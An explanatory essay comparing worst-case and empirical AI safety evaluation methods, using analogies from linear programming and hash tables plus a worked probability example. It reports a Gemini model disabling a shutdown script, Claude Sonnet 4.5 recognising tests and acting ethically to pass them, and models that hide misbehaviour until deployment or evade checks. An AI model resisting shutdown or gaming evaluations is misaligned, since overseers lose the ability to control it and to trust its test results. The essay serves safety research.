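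A story can fail the test too. In another of Christiano's stories, the AI predicts everything by simulating atoms, and people can't connect its predictions to anything they care about. Christiano rejected this version because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He kept a milder version in which the AI thinks in terms unfamiliar to people.

Christiano works this way because it is often quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to measure how it behaves, and because a method that survives this test should work even if AI develops in unexpected ways. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50% and listed feasibility among the biggest concerns about the approach.

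Red-teaming fails Christiano's test, because a model could plausibly wait for convincing evidence that the year is 2032 before misbehaving. But activation extrapolation also fails, since it would miss the model's check of the date. The argument is therefore a reason to keep looking for better methods, not to favour a losing method over search. Christiano expected to end up with convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a proof of safety. Christiano also wanted practical work to continue in parallel, partly because theory had perhaps a 50% chance of producing no big insights.

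### Reasons to plan for the worst

Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, thinks people confuse several reasons for assuming the worst. Each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason to plan for the worst | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is working against you | It will look for far-fetched options, so you need to show that it can't find a harmful one |
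| Most of the possibilities are bad | We should argue about how common the bad ones are |
| You want a general solution | A solution to the hard case should also work in easier ones |
| Your work matters most if things are worse than expected | The scenario is unlikely, but effort is worth more there |
| Many unlikely things could go wrong | Each is unlikely, but it's still worth preventing them |

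Shlegeris also mentions that people's plans tend to be too optimistic in general.

The first two reasons are easy to confuse, and Shlegeris admits confusing them until shortly before writing the post. Training isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model, so the risk of getting one depends on how common they are among the models that training might produce. If half of those were safe, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. But a dangerous model, once it exists, may choose its actions to get past the developer's checks.

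Suppose there are 1,000 ways to get past the checks and the developer blocks 990 of them. A model that picks one at random would succeed 1% of the time, but a model that can identify the remaining 10 would succeed every time. Wu and Hilton's rare tokens resemble the random case, because nobody chose the inputs to defeat a test. Their experiment is good evidence about accidental failures but much weaker evidence about failures selected by a person or by the model itself.

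### Beat the simple method first

The opposing view is that a new method should first do better than simple ones on a real task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this view in 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. It measured progress mainly by how accurately these parts could reproduce the original activations. Scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a given score meant for safety.

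The team learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built from sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. It would judge even the most ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks by what they achieve on tasks.

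One team investigated a Gemini model that sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read the model's reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutting down came first, the model always complied. The team stopped there, without using any resource-intensive tools for examining the model's internals.

Sam Marks's *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* asks interpretability researchers to beat other methods "in a fair fight", where every method gets the same materials. In one of Marks's experiments, a classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data was male and every nurse female. The researchers found the parts of the network that seemed to track gender and switched them off. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the training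 texts worked about as well. So a method can beat every baseline its inventors thought of and still lose to a simple one they missed.

*Pando* (2026) adds a way to check where an apparent gain comes from. It plants a decision rule in a model and varies whether the model gives true reasons for its answers, false reasons or none. If the true reasons describe the rule well enough, asking the model works as well as examining its internals. An internal method can improve predictions only by providing information missing from the model's answers and explanations.

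Robustness researchers have reached a similar position after years of failed defences. Rando and colleagues point out that progress has been slow even on toy problems such as small changes to images, often because of careless evaluation. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that later attacks defeated, and calls for measurable goals.

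However, failures that nobody can find are hard to turn into a measurable goal. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a measurable task can be misleading and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

Marks also sees a use for methods that don't depend on behaviour. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard training is usually the better choice when developers can see a problem in a model's outputs. Interpretability is more promising when a safe model and a deceptive one behave identically on every input the developers can produce. Marks and Christiano therefore agree on where search might fail, but they differ more on whether a method should have to succeed on a smaller task first.

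### A guarantee that lost in practice

Mathematicians faced a similar choice in linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make with limited labour and materials. The allowed plans form a solid with flat sides, and if a best plan exists, there is one at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner and improves the plan as it goes.

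In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty published problems that make the simplex method visit every corner. This is a small problem of the same type, in which x, y and z can't be negative:

maximise 100x + 10y + z

subject to x ≤ 1, 20x + y ≤ 100 and 200x + 20y + z ≤ 10,000

Dantzig's usual rule starts by increasing x, because x has the largest multiplier in the goal. It then visits all eight corners, raising the total from 0 to 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100, 9,900 and 10,000. Increasing z first would have reached 10,000 in one step. A problem like this with 50 variables has about 10¹⁵ corners, and visiting them all at a million a second would take 36 years.

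In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, always finishes in polynomial time, so its running time can't explode in this way. The method surrounds the possible answers with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and cuts it through the centre. It keeps the half that must contain the answer, fits a new ellipsoid around it and repeats. With 100 variables, each cut reduces the volume by only about 0.5%. It takes about 14,000 cuts to shrink the volume as much as halving every width would, and the method is about this slow on easy problems too.

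The simplex method usually needs only a few steps for each constraint, so people kept using it. In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation for its speed called smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses any linear program and small random errors then change its numbers. They proved that one version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average after this change, with a bound that grows as the errors get smaller. The very slow cases are therefore isolated, and a user with slightly noisy data is unlikely to encounter one. The explanation is incomplete because real problems contain many exact zeros that the random errors would alter.

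Narendra Karmarkar showed in 1984 that users didn't have to choose between speed and a guarantee in linear programming. His interior-point method takes polynomial time in the worst case and led to programs that compete with the simplex method on large problems. Commercial software now commonly offers both simplex and interior-point methods.

Users were right to ignore the ellipsoid method's guarantee when they picked a program to run, because the method was slow. That was not a good reason for researchers to give up on guarantees, though. Khachiyan's proof showed that a guarantee was possible, and five years later Karmarkar found a practical algorithm that had one. Most of the losing AI methods have no equivalent proof. Certified image classifiers have one for small changes to particular pictures, but activation extrapolation has never had a guarantee that could make up for its losses.

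### When someone can choose the hard case

Usually nobody benefits from giving a factory's software a problem that takes unusually long to solve. If it happens by accident, the user can see that the program hasn't finished and try another program. But when a safety test misses a failure, the user sees only that the model passed.

Hash tables show what can happen when someone benefits from causing the worst case. A hash table stores each item in a slot calculated from the item's name, and slows down if many items share a slot. Programmers accepted this risk because it rarely happens by chance. In 2003, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach sent a network monitor data chosen to go to the same slots. They used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, and within six minutes the monitor was missing up to 71% of the traffic. One remedy is to choose the formula at random and keep it secret, so that attackers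 can't work out which names will share a slot.

For AI, it also matters whether random noise comes before or after the adversary's choice. In smoothed analysis, the noise comes after and usually spoils the attack. Someone who writes a jailbreak controls the exact text that the model receives, so the attack can work even if nearly every similar text would be harmless. Randomised smoothing adds noise after the attacker's choice, but it protects only against changes that are small compared with the noise.

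A model can also cause the hard case itself by behaving differently when it recognises a test. According to Google DeepMind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this awareness by changing the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

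This case gives both sides some support. Behavioural tests were falsely reassuring, and looking inside the model helped to correct the mistake. But the method that worked was very simple, using a direction in the activations calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of research. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for testing methods on concrete problems in current models.

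### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a model has a 0.10 probability of containing an ordinary failure and a 0.01 probability of containing one that resists search, and never contains both. Search catches 90% of ordinary failures and none of the search-resistant ones. A new worst-case method catches 50% and 30%. If the two methods' misses are independent, the chances of missing a failure are:

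| Method | Ordinary failures missed | Search-resistant failures missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 | 0.01 × 1.00 = 0.010 | 0.020 |
| New method | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050 | 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.005 | 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007 | 0.012 |

The new method alone does almost three times as badly as search, although it is the only one that catches any search-resistant failures. To find where it would win, let r be the probability of a search-resistant failure:

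0.050 + 0.7r < 0.010 + r, so r > 0.133

Search-resistant failures would have to occur in more than about 13% of models, which would make them more common than ordinary ones.

Using both methods looks best, but most of the benefit is unrelated to the worst case. Adding the new method to search lowers the total by 0.008, and 0.005 of that comes from catching ordinary failures that search missed. A second search of a different kind might catch those just as well. If the new method catches no ordinary failures that search misses, the total with both is 0.017.

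The remaining 0.003 depends entirely on the 30%, which nobody has measured. If the true figure is zero, the new method can never beat search on its own, however common search-resistant failures are.

Supporters of worst-case methods could reply that failures aren't equally harmful. A model that hides its intentions might do far more damage than one that occasionally gives bad advice. With the original probabilities, the new method alone leads to less expected harm if a search-resistant failure is more than about 13 times as harmful as an ordinary one. That ratio seems plausible for a catastrophe. But if the method catches only 3% of search-resistant failures, they must be more than 133 times as harmful, and if it catches none, the method can't lead to less expected harm however harmful they are. High stakes therefore make it more important to measure the detection rate.

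The example also leaves out false alarms. A method that flagged every model would catch every failure but be useless, so developers would also need to know how often the new method flags safe models.

### What to use now

For a model that is about to be released, the testing budget should go to search first. The losing record is direct evidence about ordinary failures, which are the failures developers know they have. Hilton, who expects methods that use a model's internals to win eventually, still thinks better search methods would be useful even if they don't work in the worst case.

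A worst-case method may be worth adding if it costs little. Adding it may mean spending less on search, which would then catch fewer ordinary failures. In the example, search alone catches 90% of ordinary failures, and the combination still does better as long as search catches at least 74% after the cut. If the new method catches no search-resistant failures, that threshold rises to 80%. Both thresholds again assume that the two methods miss failures independently, so a developer should check how much the methods overlap on known failures before moving money away from search.

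When models face attackers or can recognise tests, developers have a reason to put effort into something other than more of the same search. That could be a worst-case method, but the Sonnet 4.5 case suggests it could also be a simple change to the model's activations.

### What to research

A losing record should count for less in deciding what to research than in deciding what to rely on, because researchers can pursue a method for years without anyone relying on it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that the next few years of its work could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

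These are personal guesses, but they show how someone can support a project that will probably fail. A 10% chance of success is far too low to justify releasing a model, but it could justify funding a small group of researchers. Christiano thinks most alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with a little for fundamentally new methods.

The strongest disagreement is about timing. When the available tasks are poor stand-ins for the real problem, Google DeepMind usually prefers to wait until more capable models provide better ones. Christiano expects that if existing methods break down, people will be overwhelmed by immediate threats and have only months or a few years to find a replacement. On that view, researchers need to start looking before they have a convincing test. He also doubts that watching the methods break down would reveal much about how to replace them.

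Theorists can use a baseline to measure progress without abandoning a method each time it loses. The Alignment Research Center credits its success on wide random networks to its decision to compete with random sampling. It had published the basic algorithm in 2022, but found the details that made it accurate only after it had a baseline to beat.

They also need a point at which to give up. Christiano thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6–12 months if ARC's bet has failed. Mike Winer, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate, and would regard continued failure on toy examples as "a huge red flag". Losing to search on a large language model would be weaker evidence of failure, because ARC doesn't claim to have a method for one yet.

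### What to claim in a safety case

Neither a winning record nor a good theory is enough for a safety case. In the example, suppose search never raises false alarms and finds nothing. The probability that the model has a search-resistant failure then rises from 1% to 1.1%, because the clean result rules out many of the models with ordinary failures. Even a perfect search for ordinary failures would leave it at about 1.1%, so a developer can't lower it by searching harder.

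Even with the assumed detection rate of 30%, the new method would lower the probability only to about 0.8% if it also found nothing. To get the probability below 0.1%, the method would have to catch about 91% of search-resistant failures. The developer would need evidence for that detection rate and a separate justification for the starting probability of 1%.

A safety case needs the probability itself to be meaningful, so the rough estimates that Matolcsi thinks could help with training wouldn't be enough. Matolcsi describes the 2024 experiment as a negative result for ARC's methods, so it would be a poor basis for including an estimate from those methods.

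A reviewer can find gaps in a safety case by looking for plausible failure stories, as Christiano does. If the reviewer suggests that the model might recognise the tests, the developer can't dismiss this just because it sounds unlikely. Following Shlegeris, the developer would have to argue that the model isn't selecting its behaviour to pass the tests, or that it couldn't find a harmful option that the safeguards miss. If the developer can do neither, they should state the gap in the safety case and limit what the model is allowed to do.

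An unbeaten defence also deserves less credit than it might seem to, because it may be unbeaten only because nobody has seriously tried to break it. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, attacks on large language models are so expensive that many outside researchers will lack the resources or the incentive to test published defences. A safety case that cites a defence's record should therefore also include who attacked it and how much they spent.
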